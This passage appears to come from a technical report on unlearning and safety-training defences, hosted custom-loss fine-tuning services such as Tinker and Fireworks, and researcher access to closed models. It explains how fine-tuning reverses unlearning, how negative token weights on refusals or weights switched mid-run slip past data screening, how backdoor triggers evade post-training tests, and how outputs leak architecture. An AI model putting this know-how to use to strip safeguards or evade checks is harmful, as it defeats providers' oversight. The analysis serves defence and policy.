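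A closed model with a fine-tuning service is harder to protect, because customers can change the weights without seeing them. The ten harmless biology texts that undid RMU would probably pass any check for dangerous training data. A customer could even reverse the unlearning by accident.

The provider, though, has the advantage of controlling the model after the customer's training ends. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no tested method withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning, but the paper's own method, K-FADE, produces a change to the weights that a provider can add again after each fine-tuning job. The provider can also test the new model before releasing it to the customer.

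Defences that fail against a determined attacker may still help against a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues tried an attack with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, which is closer to what might get past a provider's checks. After they tuned its settings, Booster, a defence that makes harmful training less effective, reduced the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it reduced the score only to 0.41.

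*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that once a model's weights are public, its developer can't restrict access or filter inputs and outputs. Any protection then has to survive whatever training the new owner chooses. The strongest results so far come from filtering the training data and from distillation, which both require much more training than ordinary fine-tuning. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights, so a developer who relies on suppressed knowledge also relies on keeping the weights secure.

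## Hosted training services that accept user-written losses, 2025–2026

Several of the defences described above need control over individual training steps as well as a different loss. With a training API, the user writes a program that requests one training step at a time, so they can control which texts go into each step and when to update the weights. Two commercial services, Tinker and Fireworks' Training API, also let the user define the loss.

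### Tinker and Fireworks' Training API

Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched Tinker as a closed beta in October 2025. The Decoder reported that at launch Tinker worked with open-weight Llama and Qwen models, including one with 235 billion weights. Tinker became generally available in December.

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes Tinker's basic commands, which create a LoRA adapter on the server, compute gradients for a batch of text, update the adapter, sample from the model and download the adapter. The user's program can combine these commands into supervised training, DPO or reinforcement learning.

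By April 2026, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* included 22 open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5. Seven were base models, which suit research on knowledge learned in pretraining. Zephyr-7B was not on the list, so researchers comparing a new unlearning loss with the published WMDP scores would have had to rerun the older methods on another model. In July, Thinking Machines added its own open-weight model, Inkling, which the company acknowledges is not the strongest available.

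Tinker also briefly offered a model whose weights were not yet public. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that users could fine-tune the new model, which has 594 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The company planned to release the weights the following week, after external safety testing. Tinker's instructions for custom losses don't exclude any model, so users could presumably train this one on their own losses before the release.

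Fireworks AI's Training API uses many of the same commands as Tinker and comes in two forms. Serverless Training trains LoRA adapters on machines that customers share, while Dedicated Training reserves machines for one customer, supports more models and can train all of a model's weights. One example in the documentation loads Qwen3-8B with a LoRA rank of 0, so it adds no adapter.

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so many users can share the same hardware because they all need the same base model and differ only in their small adapters. Redwood Research notes that Tinker's design could support full-weight training, but without the advantage of shared hardware. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), models trained with LoRA often give lower-quality output than fully fine-tuned ones, although Thinking Machines says its version of LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

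LoRA has another drawback for unlearning. The original weights still contain the knowledge, so anyone who can switch off the adapter gets it back.

### How the server trains on a loss it never receives

Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker handles a loss that exists only on the user's computer:

1. The user's program sends a batch of tokenized text to the server.
2. The server runs the model and returns the log-probability of each target token.
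3. The user's computer calculates the loss from these numbers, along with its derivative for each log-probability. The derivative measures how fast the loss would change if that log-probability changed.
4. The program sends the derivatives to the server.
5. The server runs the model again, multiplies each log-probability by its derivative and adds up the products. It then computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the model's weights.

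A separate command uses the gradient to update the weights. Fireworks' custom losses work the same way.

The weighted sum in the last step is called a surrogate loss. The chain rule shows why it gives the right gradient. Let θ be the model's trainable weights and ℓₜ the log-probability of target token t. The user's loss is some function f of these log-probabilities:

L = f(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ)

The weights affect L only through the log-probabilities, so:

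∂L/∂θ = Σₜ (∂f/∂ℓₜ) · (∂ℓₜ/∂θ)

Let gₜ be the value of ∂f/∂ℓₜ at the current weights. The server treats each gₜ as a fixed number in the surrogate loss:

S = Σₜ gₜ · ℓₜ

∂S/∂θ = Σₜ gₜ · (∂ℓₜ/∂θ)

The two gradients are equal for any differentiable f, so the server needs only one number per token from the loss, however complicated the loss is.

The equality holds only at the weights for which the user computed the derivatives. Suppose the loss is ℓ², where ℓ is a single log-probability equal to −3. The derivative is −6, so the surrogate loss is −6ℓ. If a training step moves ℓ to −2, the correct derivative becomes −4, but the old surrogate's is still −6. The user's program therefore has to repeat the whole procedure at every step.

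NPO provides a fuller example. Suppose the forget set contains a two-token answer. The reference model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and training has so far reduced the first to 0.4 and left the second at 0.9. The whole answer is now half as likely as under the reference model, so r = log 0.5 = −0.693. With β = 1, the derivative of the NPO loss for each token's log-probability is the gradient weight W given earlier:

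W = 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the reference model | −0.223 | −0.105 |
| Log-probability the server returns | −0.916 | −0.105 |
| Derivative of the NPO loss | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Surrogate gradient at the token's logit | 0.667 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.400 | 0.667 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.067 |

The surrogate loss is 0.667·ℓ₁ + 0.667·ℓ₂. Both gradients in the last row are positive, so a training step lowers both logits. Differentiating the NPO formula directly gives the same two gradients. The NPO formula depends on the probability of the whole answer, so it puts the same weight on both tokens even though only the first has become less likely.

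The reference model doesn't change, so the user can compute its log-probabilities once for a fixed dataset and store them. Fireworks AI provides a frozen reference client for this purpose.

Custom losses are slower because they require an extra forward pass through the model. Thinking Machines and Fireworks AI both document that a custom loss takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one and up to 3 times as long. The 1.5 figure fits LoRA training, where the forward pass and the backward pass, which computes gradients, take roughly equal amounts of computation, so a second forward pass adds about half. In full-weight training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the increase should be closer to a third. Thinking Machines attributes the longer elapsed time to how its servers schedule the operations.

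The network traffic is small. For a batch of four 512-token texts, the server returns 2,048 log-probabilities, or about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. In the RMU example, a single layer's activations for a batch of that size took up 17 megabytes.

### Signed token weights

A service doesn't need any special code to train on the surrogate loss. Tinker's built-in cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-probability by a weight wₜ and reverses the sign:

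L = −Σₜ wₜ · ℓₜ

Setting each wₜ to −gₜ turns this into the surrogate loss, so the service must accept negative weights. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes weights of 0 or 1 for ordinary supervised training, but the field accepts any floating-point number. North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, which documents an independent client library for Tinker, confirms that the library sends the negative gradient as the weight.

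A service that returns log-probabilities and accepts signed token weights can therefore run any differentiable loss on the log-probabilities of given tokens. The provider doesn't need to know the formula or run the user's code on the machines that hold the model. Thinking Machines says explicitly that with Tinker the loss function stays on the user's computer, although Redwood Research's description of Tinker suggests that the server evaluates it.

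OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning has part of this design, since it lets customers give whole messages a weight of 0 or 1. To run custom losses, it would have to accept positive and negative weights for individual tokens, return log-probabilities during training, and let customers send new weights before each update.

The loss can depend on several texts at once. DPO compares two answers, and one of Thinking Machines' examples calculates the variance of the log-probabilities across a batch. The user's program only has to collect all the log-probabilities before it computes the derivatives.

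Some losses don't need the extra run of the model. Gradient ascent is cross-entropy with every weight set to −1, and gradient difference adds positive weights on the retain set. These weights are fixed, so the user can send them with the text and use the faster built-in loss.

Negative weights also make it harder to screen training data for misuse. A file of refusals looks harmless, but training on it with weights of −1 makes the model less likely to refuse. A filter applied only to the text would miss this, so the provider has to check the weights too. DPO creates the same problem when a customer submits refusals as the rejected answers.

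Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that fine-tuning access allows more misuse than prompting alone. It argues that the risk is still lower than with public weights, because the provider can monitor customers, maintain safeguards and withdraw access.

### Which losses can run

The table shows which of the losses described so far can run on a service that returns log-probabilities and accepts signed token weights. The text below explains any differences between the two services.

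| Loss | Can it run? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, gradient ascent, gradient difference | Fully | Fixed token weights |
| NPO, SimNPO | Fully | One log-probability per token, and stored reference values for NPO |
| DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO | Fully | Log-probabilities of whole answers, and stored reference values for the first three |
| Qi and colleagues' protection of the first tokens | Fully | Current and reference log-probabilities for each token |
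| KL penalty estimated from samples | Fully | Fresh answers from the current model and their log-probabilities |
| Whole-vocabulary KL | Approximately | Probabilities of every token at every position |
| RMU and its variants | Not at all | Each token's activations at a chosen layer |
| RR | Not at all | Each token's activations at two chosen layers |
| RepBend | Not at all | Activations, although its KL term could run approximately |
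| TAR | Not at all | Activations, next-token distributions, and gradients from a simulated attack |
| UNDO | Not at all | Control over the weights to shrink them and add noise |

"Fully" means that the service can compute the right gradient, not that the loss works well.

The sampled KL penalty is easy to get wrong, as Fireworks' sample code showed. Thinking Machines avoids that mistake in its reinforcement learning code by including the penalty in the reward.

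### Approximating a whole-vocabulary KL penalty

An exact KL penalty on the whole next-token distribution would require much more network traffic. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same batch of 2,048 positions would produce about 205 million log-probabilities, or about 0.8 gigabytes, and the user would have to send back the same number of derivatives.

Tinker allows an approximation that uses fewer resources, because a custom loss can use several candidate tokens at the same position. In Thinking Machines' example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, with four options labelled A to D. The user's function receives the log-probabilities of these four letters and no other tokens in the vocabulary. It converts them to probabilities that add up to 1 and trains the model to choose B, for Paris.

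A user could apply the same feature to a KL penalty by choosing K likely tokens at each position and treating all the others as one group. The probability of that group is 1 minus the sum of the K probabilities, so the server doesn't have to return anything more:

KL_K = Σₖ p(k) · log[p(k) / p_ref(k)] + p(rest) · log[p(rest) / p_ref(rest)]

In the sky example, one training step lowered the probability of "blue" from 0.665 to 0.362, and the full KL divergence from the old distribution was about 0.22. If the user tracks only "blue" and groups the other two tokens, the divergence is 0.19.

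Grouping tokens can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. The approximation misses any probability that moves within the group, such as from one rare token to another. The K tokens should therefore include those that are likely under the current model as well as those likely under the reference. Otherwise the penalty may not reflect a newly learned harmful answer.

On Fireworks, the user can request the K most likely tokens at each position only when running the model without computing gradients, and the custom-loss command doesn't accept that setting. A user could probably work around this by submitting the same text several times with different target tokens, because the input text and the targets are separate fields. The cost would rise in proportion to K. Dedicated Training also has a ready-made recipe, called top-k forward KL, for training one model to imitate another.

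### Fireworks' pooled hidden states

A custom loss on Fireworks can receive activations instead of log-probabilities, but only after the server pools them into one vector per text. The user can choose either the mean of the text's activation vectors or the vector at the last token.

This is not enough for RMU, which compares every token's activations with a target. Suppose the target is (4, 3), as in the earlier example, and a hazardous text has two tokens with activations (8, 0) and (0, 6). Their mean is (4, 3), so a loss based on the mean's distance from the target is zero. RMU's loss is 25, the square of each vector's distance of 5 from the target.

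Mean pooling also gives every token's activations the same gradient, even if two tokens' activations need to move in opposite directions. RMU and RR compute a separate gradient for each token.

RR could also appear to have succeeded when it hadn't. Suppose a harmful answer has two tokens whose frozen vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training reverses only the second. The mean moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the original, so a rerouting loss on the mean would be zero even though the first token's activations haven't changed.

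With last-token pooling, a user could get a separate vector for each token by having the program submit every prefix of the text. A 512-token passage would require 512 texts totaling 131,328 tokens, about 256 times the original length.

Fireworks documents no way to choose which layer the vectors come from, and the settings for a new adapter don't let users choose which layers to train. Ordinary RMU failed at layers 11 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, so it might also fail on a service that exposes only a late layer, even with a vector for each token.

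The pooled vectors might still help with DPO. CHES, the score that predicts which preference pairs will make the preferred answer less likely, uses the sum of the activation vectors from which a model predicts an answer's tokens. A user could get the sum for any text by multiplying its mean vector by its number of tokens. Subtracting the prompt's sum from the sum for the prompt plus answer would give the answer's sum, because a language model's activations on a prompt don't depend on what comes after it. The user would have to leave the last token off both texts, since the model predicts each token from the position before it.

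This would work only if Fireworks takes the vectors from the final layer, averages them over all tokens and doesn't rescale them. Its documentation doesn't specify any of these.

Redwood Research says work on model internals is the main kind of research that still requires direct access to a frontier model's weights. Thinking Machines makes a similar distinction in its plan for staged releases, with fine-tuning and custom losses in one stage and access to internals for vetted safety researchers in another. RMU and RR would need an intermediate service that computes gradients from activations without giving users the weights.

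### Losses that depend on later training

Both services work well for relearning tests. Fireworks lets users save and restore the weights and optimizer state, so they can start many attacks from the same unlearned model. Each attack can use ordinary cross-entropy, which avoids the overhead of a custom loss.

Training a model to resist those attacks is harder. In the earlier TAR example, a simulated attack moved a weight from 2 to 5. A hosted service can compute the gradient at 5, but its ordinary update command would then update the weight from 5. The user needs to restore the weight to 2 and apply the gradient there.

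Fireworks' documentation doesn't specify whether a gradient is kept when the user restores an earlier state. If the gradient is kept, the service could run a simplified form of TAR that replaces the entropy term with a loss on given tokens and the activation penalty with a penalty on output probabilities. NPO with sharpness-aware minimization also needs the gradient to be kept, because it computes a gradient at slightly shifted weights and applies it to the original ones.

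An exact look-ahead loss is even less feasible, because it requires the gradient of the final loss through every step of the simulated attack. That gradient depends on how each step's gradient changes with the starting weights. The surrogate loss matches the user's loss only in its first derivative. For the squared log-probability, the second derivative is 2, while the surrogate's is 0. Differentiating through steps taken with the surrogate could therefore give the wrong gradient, even though each step was correct.

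UNDO requires adding random noise to a model's weights. Fireworks can train all of the weights, but it has no training command that adds noise to them.

### Early use in safety research

Redwood Research had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement. Redwood expected Tinker to make reinforcement learning experiments much easier and to lead to more safety papers that use reinforcement learning on large models.

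In its own safety study of Inkling, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reported that the modified models provided no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. It doesn't identify the loss or say whether the training ran on Tinker, so the study isn't evidence about custom losses.

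Hosted services offer little advantage for the small models in most unlearning papers. Zou and colleagues needed only 20 minutes on one GPU to train each RR model. The services are more useful for models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5, which few academic groups have the hardware to train. A researcher could use Tinker to test whether NPO's results on 7-billion-parameter models hold for these much larger ones, but could not run the same test for RMU.

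## Requests for custom losses on closed models, 2022–2026

Tinker and Fireworks show that a company can train a model on a user's custom loss without receiving the loss function itself, but they do this almost entirely with open-weight models. Researchers who want to set the loss on a closed frontier model depend on its developer. Since 2023, several reports have proposed what access developers should give researchers, and some explicitly include custom losses.

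### From structured access to a research API

The proposals build on structured access, an idea Toby Shevlane set out in 2022. Under this approach, the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it only through controlled interactions, with technical and often bureaucratic limits. Shevlane, as quoted by Bucknall and Trager, says the controls should stop users from doing harm with the system and from escaping its restrictions by "modifying or reproducing the system".

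A custom loss is compatible with this definition if the fine-tuning happens under the developer's control, although the definition seems to rule it out because fine-tuning modifies the system. With the developer in control, the researcher changes a private copy of the model, or an adapter attached to it, and never holds the weights.

Bucknall and Trager asked what minimum access to models safety research needs. In April 2023 they collected 66 papers, of which 30 had been published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited those. They recorded how the researchers behind each paper had accessed the models they studied.

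| Research area | Papers | Own organization's model | API | Open-source model | Several of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the alignment papers used an API, and almost three-quarters of them fine-tuned a model. Bucknall and Trager suggest that the need for fine-tuning may explain why these researchers avoided APIs. The sample makes the pattern look stronger than it is, though, because 37 of the 66 papers came from private firms, whose researchers mostly studied models their employers had built. Academics wrote 18 of the papers, and five of those used an API.

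Published papers also can't show which projects researchers gave up, so Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access largely determined which projects they took on. One couldn't start studying how models respond to fine-tuning without a practical way to fine-tune them. This researcher couldn't use the largest open-source models instead, because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated.

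Eight interviewees also complained that providers disclosed too little about their models. In one case from the literature, a researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned that the model had never had such training. Researchers could make the same mistake in experiments with losses, since anyone comparing NPO with a provider's standard fine-tuning needs to know what the standard method does.

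Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research API that offers at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible fine-tuning for trusted researchers who can show they need it. Custom losses presumably count as more flexible fine-tuning, since their report's taxonomy lists them separately from supervised fine-tuning.

The recommended API would not let researchers view or change activations, which Bucknall and Trager considered too sensitive while the methods that use them were still immature. It could therefore have supported NPO but not RMU, which Li and colleagues published the following year. Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy suggests a workaround. A researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their values if the developer's machines do the calculation, and an activation-level loss could run the same way.

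### How custom losses became white-box access

Later proposals concentrated on audits. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and others argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send prompts and read the answers. Auditors can try only a small number of prompts, and the choice of prompts biases the result. They may also misjudge what caused an answer because they don't know how the model works. The alternative is white-box access, which gives auditors access to the model's internals.

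*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, compared the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of the developers' APIs offered sampling and fine-tuning, but none offered the deeper access that some research requires. The developers also chose which researchers to admit, so they could favour projects that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

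Harrington and Vermeulen asked developers to set up structured access programmes and asked policymakers to create a programme with an independent mediator. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar arrangement, under which researchers can request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to fill this gap.

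| Level | Access to the model includes | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | Log-probabilities, logits, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | State of the art |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss | More innovative processes |

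Under this scheme, a developer could meet the "state of the art" standard without offering custom losses. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for models with a step change in capabilities, or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, then adopted these levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

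The framework puts fine-tuning at AL2 and full write access (the ability to change the model's internals freely) at AL3. It has no entry for custom losses, so a developer who follows it would have to decide whether training with NPO counts as fine-tuning or as full write access, and the two levels carry different safeguards.

Both 2026 frameworks concern evaluators, who want to know what a model can do. Evaluators can often find out by fine-tuning on suitable data with ordinary cross-entropy, as in the relearning tests. Researchers who develop unlearning methods need the custom loss, and neither framework is designed for them.

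### Where a loss on log-probabilities belongs

Charnock and colleagues define custom-loss fine-tuning as the ability to specify the function that determines how the model's parameters are updated. The definition covers both NPO and RMU, although they require very different access.

| Loss | What the researcher must see | Level at which Charnock and colleagues allow it | What the service must also accept |
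|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Nothing beyond ordinary fine-tuning | AL2 | Negative token weights |
| NPO, SimNPO, DPO variants | Log-probabilities of tokens in the submitted texts | AL2 | New signed weights at each step |
| RMU, RR | Activations of every token at chosen layers | AL2 for limited viewing, AL3 for full access | Gradients on those activations |

An evaluator at AL2 can already see log-probabilities and fine-tune on unfiltered data. To run NPO, the evaluator would only need to send the server one signed number per token at each step, as Tinker's users do. The server would not have to expose gradients or weights.

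The evaluator would gain more control over training but little more power to do harm, because unfiltered fine-tuning already allows training on harmful answers. Qi and colleagues found that such training could undo a small model's safety training in a few steps. For these evaluators, losses on log-probabilities fit AL2 better than AL3. RMU and RR fit AL3 if the calculation happens on the researcher's computer.

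For ordinary customers, a custom loss is a much larger step up from supervised fine-tuning, because the provider usually filters their training data and a custom loss would let them get around the filter. The frameworks would be clearer if they rated what a researcher can see separately from what the researcher can change.

### Misuse and the limits of screening

Developers have good reasons to refuse. A researcher studying the removal of safety training will at some point have a version of a frontier model that helps with harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack, and that its behaviour could embarrass the developer if it became public.

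An honest researcher can also lose control of an account. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 theft in which attackers took access tokens from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, and used them to extract data from its customers' Salesforce systems. Someone who stole a laboratory's login could similarly gain access to a fine-tuned model that doesn't refuse requests.

Harrington and Vermeulen point out that safety researchers and attackers look alike to developers, because both try to make the model produce what the terms of service forbid. Developers have suspended accounts over such work, including those of researchers who tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material.

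Screening becomes much harder when the customer controls the loss. As described earlier, a filter that checks only the text lets through a file of refusals with negative weights. It also blocks a researcher who submits a forget set full of hazardous text to make a model unlearn dangerous biology.

Checking the loss weights helps, but they can change at every step. A run could give refusals a weight of +1 for the first 100 steps and −1 for the next 200, and a reviewer who looked only at the beginning would see ordinary safety training. On a service like Tinker, the provider also can't read the loss function to find out what the customer intends.

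The provider could test the finished model instead, as OpenAI does after DPO jobs. That test would miss a model that gives harmful answers only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce such a model.

Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the riskiest kind of access overall. They give it their highest rating for the risks of manipulating the model, removing its safeguards, using it to cause harm, and keeping access after the agreed period. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

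Their definition of manipulation assumes that all later users of the model are affected. That holds if someone alters the shared model, but a custom loss that trains a separate adapter leaves every other customer's model unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning and direct weight changes also share a single set of ratings, so the ratings can't show how much risk a custom loss adds beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning.

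### What outputs reveal about a model

Developers also worry that outsiders will work out how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues cite Carlini and others (2024), who used a model's log-probabilities to find the length of its activation vectors, a detail companies often keep secret.

A toy model shows how this is possible. Suppose the last activation vector has two entries, and the output weights are (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "grey" and (1, 1) for "green". The logit for "green" is then always the sum of the other two. One prompt might give the logits 2, 1 and 3, and another 1, 4 and 5. An outsider who notices the pattern can conclude that the three logits are computed from only two numbers.

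If the vector has 4,096 entries, the pattern appears once the outsider has the logits of more than 4,096 tokens on more than 4,096 prompts. That is about 16.8 million numbers, which a program can easily collect. Log-probabilities work nearly as well, because at each position they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token.

NPO gives the researcher much less information, because it needs only one log-probability at each position, while the pattern is a relationship between several tokens' logits at the same position. A user could still collect the missing values by submitting the same text repeatedly with different target tokens. The provider can watch for this or limit the number of targets per position, but a limit would also make it harder to approximate a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary.

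Activations are more revealing. Their length is visible, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to them can approximate the weights with little difficulty. In the simplest case, a layer computes h = Wx, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the first and second columns of W. Real layers are more complicated, but someone with enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could train a copy of it.

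RMU uses the activations of a single layer, so a researcher would see that layer's outputs but not its inputs. This protection disappears if the service lets researchers choose a different layer for each run, because one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Restricting them to one fixed layer would hinder the research, because RMU and RR require a search over layers to work well.

### Staff, money and secrecy

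Even a safe service takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may have few people who know how to set up the necessary safeguards, and that those people may be busy. Staff also have to vet applicants, answer questions and keep the service running. Bucknall and Trager consider the cost of computing a strong disincentive unless the developer benefits from the research.

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards against seven kinds of risk. They make the developer alone responsible for every technical measure, including secure computing environments from which nothing can be exported, multifactor authentication and login credentials that expire automatically. Most of the procedural measures and all the contractual ones are a joint responsibility.

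The framework's list has no row for manipulation of the model, although this is one of the main dangers it associates with write access. The closest measure is sandboxed fine-tuning, which it lists as a protection against jailbreaks. The framework therefore gives little specific guidance to a developer who wants to offer custom losses.

### How a developer could limit the risks

Most of the proposals address these objections by offering more access to fewer people. Bucknall and Trager suggest tiers of trust, with confidentiality agreements for the more sensitive kinds of access. At every tier, researchers would get only the access their project requires. A board independent of the company's own research could weigh the benefits and risks of each application.

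In a tier for output-level losses, the developer could check the applicant and the project, then provide a training service that returns log-probabilities and accepts signed weights. The resulting model would stay in a separate environment where only the approved researchers could sample from it, and the developer would delete it when the project ends. The model wouldn't need to pass the safety test for public deployment, because the developer knows that it may be harmful.

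The developer can also monitor training without understanding the loss, by measuring the model's log-probabilities on a private set of refusals and hazardous answers every few steps. In the example where the weights on refusals change from +1 to −1, the refusals would become less likely soon after the change. This check could still miss a secret trigger phrase, so the developer would still need to trust the researcher.

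Bucknall and Trager concede that confidentiality under tiered access could prevent researchers from publishing results that depend on sensitive details, and that it is hard to decide fairly who belongs in which tier and what counts as research. Researchers studying unlearning could usually publish their formula and benchmark scores without describing the model's architecture, but a full account of RMU would include the target layer.

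The fear of theft can be addressed more directly, because none of these losses requires the weights to leave the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues say that this kind of API, or working at the developer's offices, can reduce the risks of white-box access. They point to industries where reviewers undergo background checks and read confidential material in guarded rooms with escorts.

On-site work would suit RMU and RR because the activations would never leave the building, but it is less suitable for long projects. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week would leave little time for the many runs that tuning RMU requires.

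OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy tools, proposed another option. Outsiders write their audit code using a mock version of an AI system, and the developer runs it on the real one. For a custom loss, the mock version could be a small open-weight model with the same interface, and the researcher would get back benchmark scores instead of activations.

This also solves part of the screening problem, because the developer can read the loss function before running it. But the researcher has to reveal an unpublished idea to a company that may be working on the same subject. Settings that work on the mock model may also fail on the real one. The right scale for RMU varies greatly between models, so the developer would have to run the code many times and return enough information for the researcher to tune the scale.

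To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person at the developer and shared standards, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation. Bucknall and Trager, like Harrington and Vermeulen, propose that an independent organization take over the vetting. That would also address the complaint that developers select their own critics, but the developer would still have to build and secure the service.

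These measures make a good case for allowing output-level losses in a trusted tier. Tinker and Fireworks have already solved the engineering problem, and the researcher would learn little more than log-probabilities reveal. The case for activation-level losses is weaker if the activations leave the developer's machines, but much stronger if the developer computes the loss.

### OpenAI ends self-serve fine-tuning

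In 2023, OpenAI let some academics fine-tune GPT-4 while that option was still experimental. In 2026, it began to withdraw fine-tuning altogether, according to its list of retired models and features.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start jobs |
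| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with all their fine-tuned versions |

A GPT-4.1 model that a customer trains just before the deadline will therefore be available for little more than a week. OpenAI says it may be able to provide dedicated capacity for some models after shutdown, but customers have to ask its sales team. Bucknall and Trager had recommended that research APIs keep old models available so that others can reproduce published results.

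The May restriction already prevented university research groups that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model from starting, whatever their project or loss function. From January 2027, OpenAI's self-serve platform won't offer new supervised fine-tuning to anyone, so it will fall short of the minimum that Bucknall and Trager set in 2023.

OpenAI gives no reason for the decision in its notice. The security objections, low demand or the cost of maintaining the service could have contributed. The withdrawal applies to self-serve jobs and doesn't rule out private arrangements with customers or researchers.

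Google continues to expand fine-tuning for Gemini, so not every company is leaving the fine-tuning business. But Google still offers only the standard methods, which doesn't help researchers who want to change the loss.

### What research programmes grant

Developers support outside researchers mostly by giving them free use of existing products. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined public documents for 15 academic access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026 and analysed the ten that met her criteria. The table lists the eight whose names mention OpenAI, Anthropic, one of their products or Google's cloud, and adds the safety grants for Tinker.

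| Programme | What it grants |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats, meaning user accounts |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Project credits |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | A mixture of benefits |
| University of Toronto DSI Claude API Credit Award | Credits |
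| Stanford HAI Google Cloud Credit Grants | Credits |
| Tinker safety research grants | Up to $50,000 in training credits |

Credits buy only the access a service already sells. After 7 May, a group that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model couldn't use OpenAI credits to start fine-tuning one, unless a programme made a separate exception. A seat gives even less technical control, because its holder uses the finished chatbot.

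Google runs none of the ten programmes. Stanford University runs the one that distributes Google Cloud credits. Google may still have its own programme, because Lavinda excluded programmes whose deadlines had passed and two that offered general cloud credits. She also didn't record whether each programme allows fine-tuning or access to model internals, so some may have special arrangements that her study doesn't cover.

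Her main concern was what happens after an award. Six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of whether researchers used it or what they achieved. One American university required staff to have even free AI tools reviewed. Lavinda, who led a research team there, asked for approval to use 25 seats that Anthropic had awarded the team and had received no substantive reply after 18 days.

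That is a single case, and she doesn't claim that the university refused, but it shows that a trusted tier could also fail on the researcher's side. A university that takes weeks to review ordinary chatbot accounts may take much longer to approve a project that trains a frontier model to misbehave and involves confidentiality terms and security checks.

The grants from Thinking Machines are the only ones in the table that pay for a service that supports custom losses. The suggested topics include training that makes safeguards resistant to tampering, and estimates of the worst harm a model could do after someone fine-tunes it. Another suggestion is to train a model in defensive cyber skills and measure how much its offensive skills improve as a side effect. The company also wants to know whether small, cheap training runs can predict the results of larger ones.

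Most of these projects can use the losses that Tinker already supports. Research on tamper resistance would run into the limits described earlier, because TAR in its original form needs activations and simulated attacks. The grants cover only open-weight models, so they don't help a researcher who needs to train a closed one.

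## Experiments outsiders could run on frontier models

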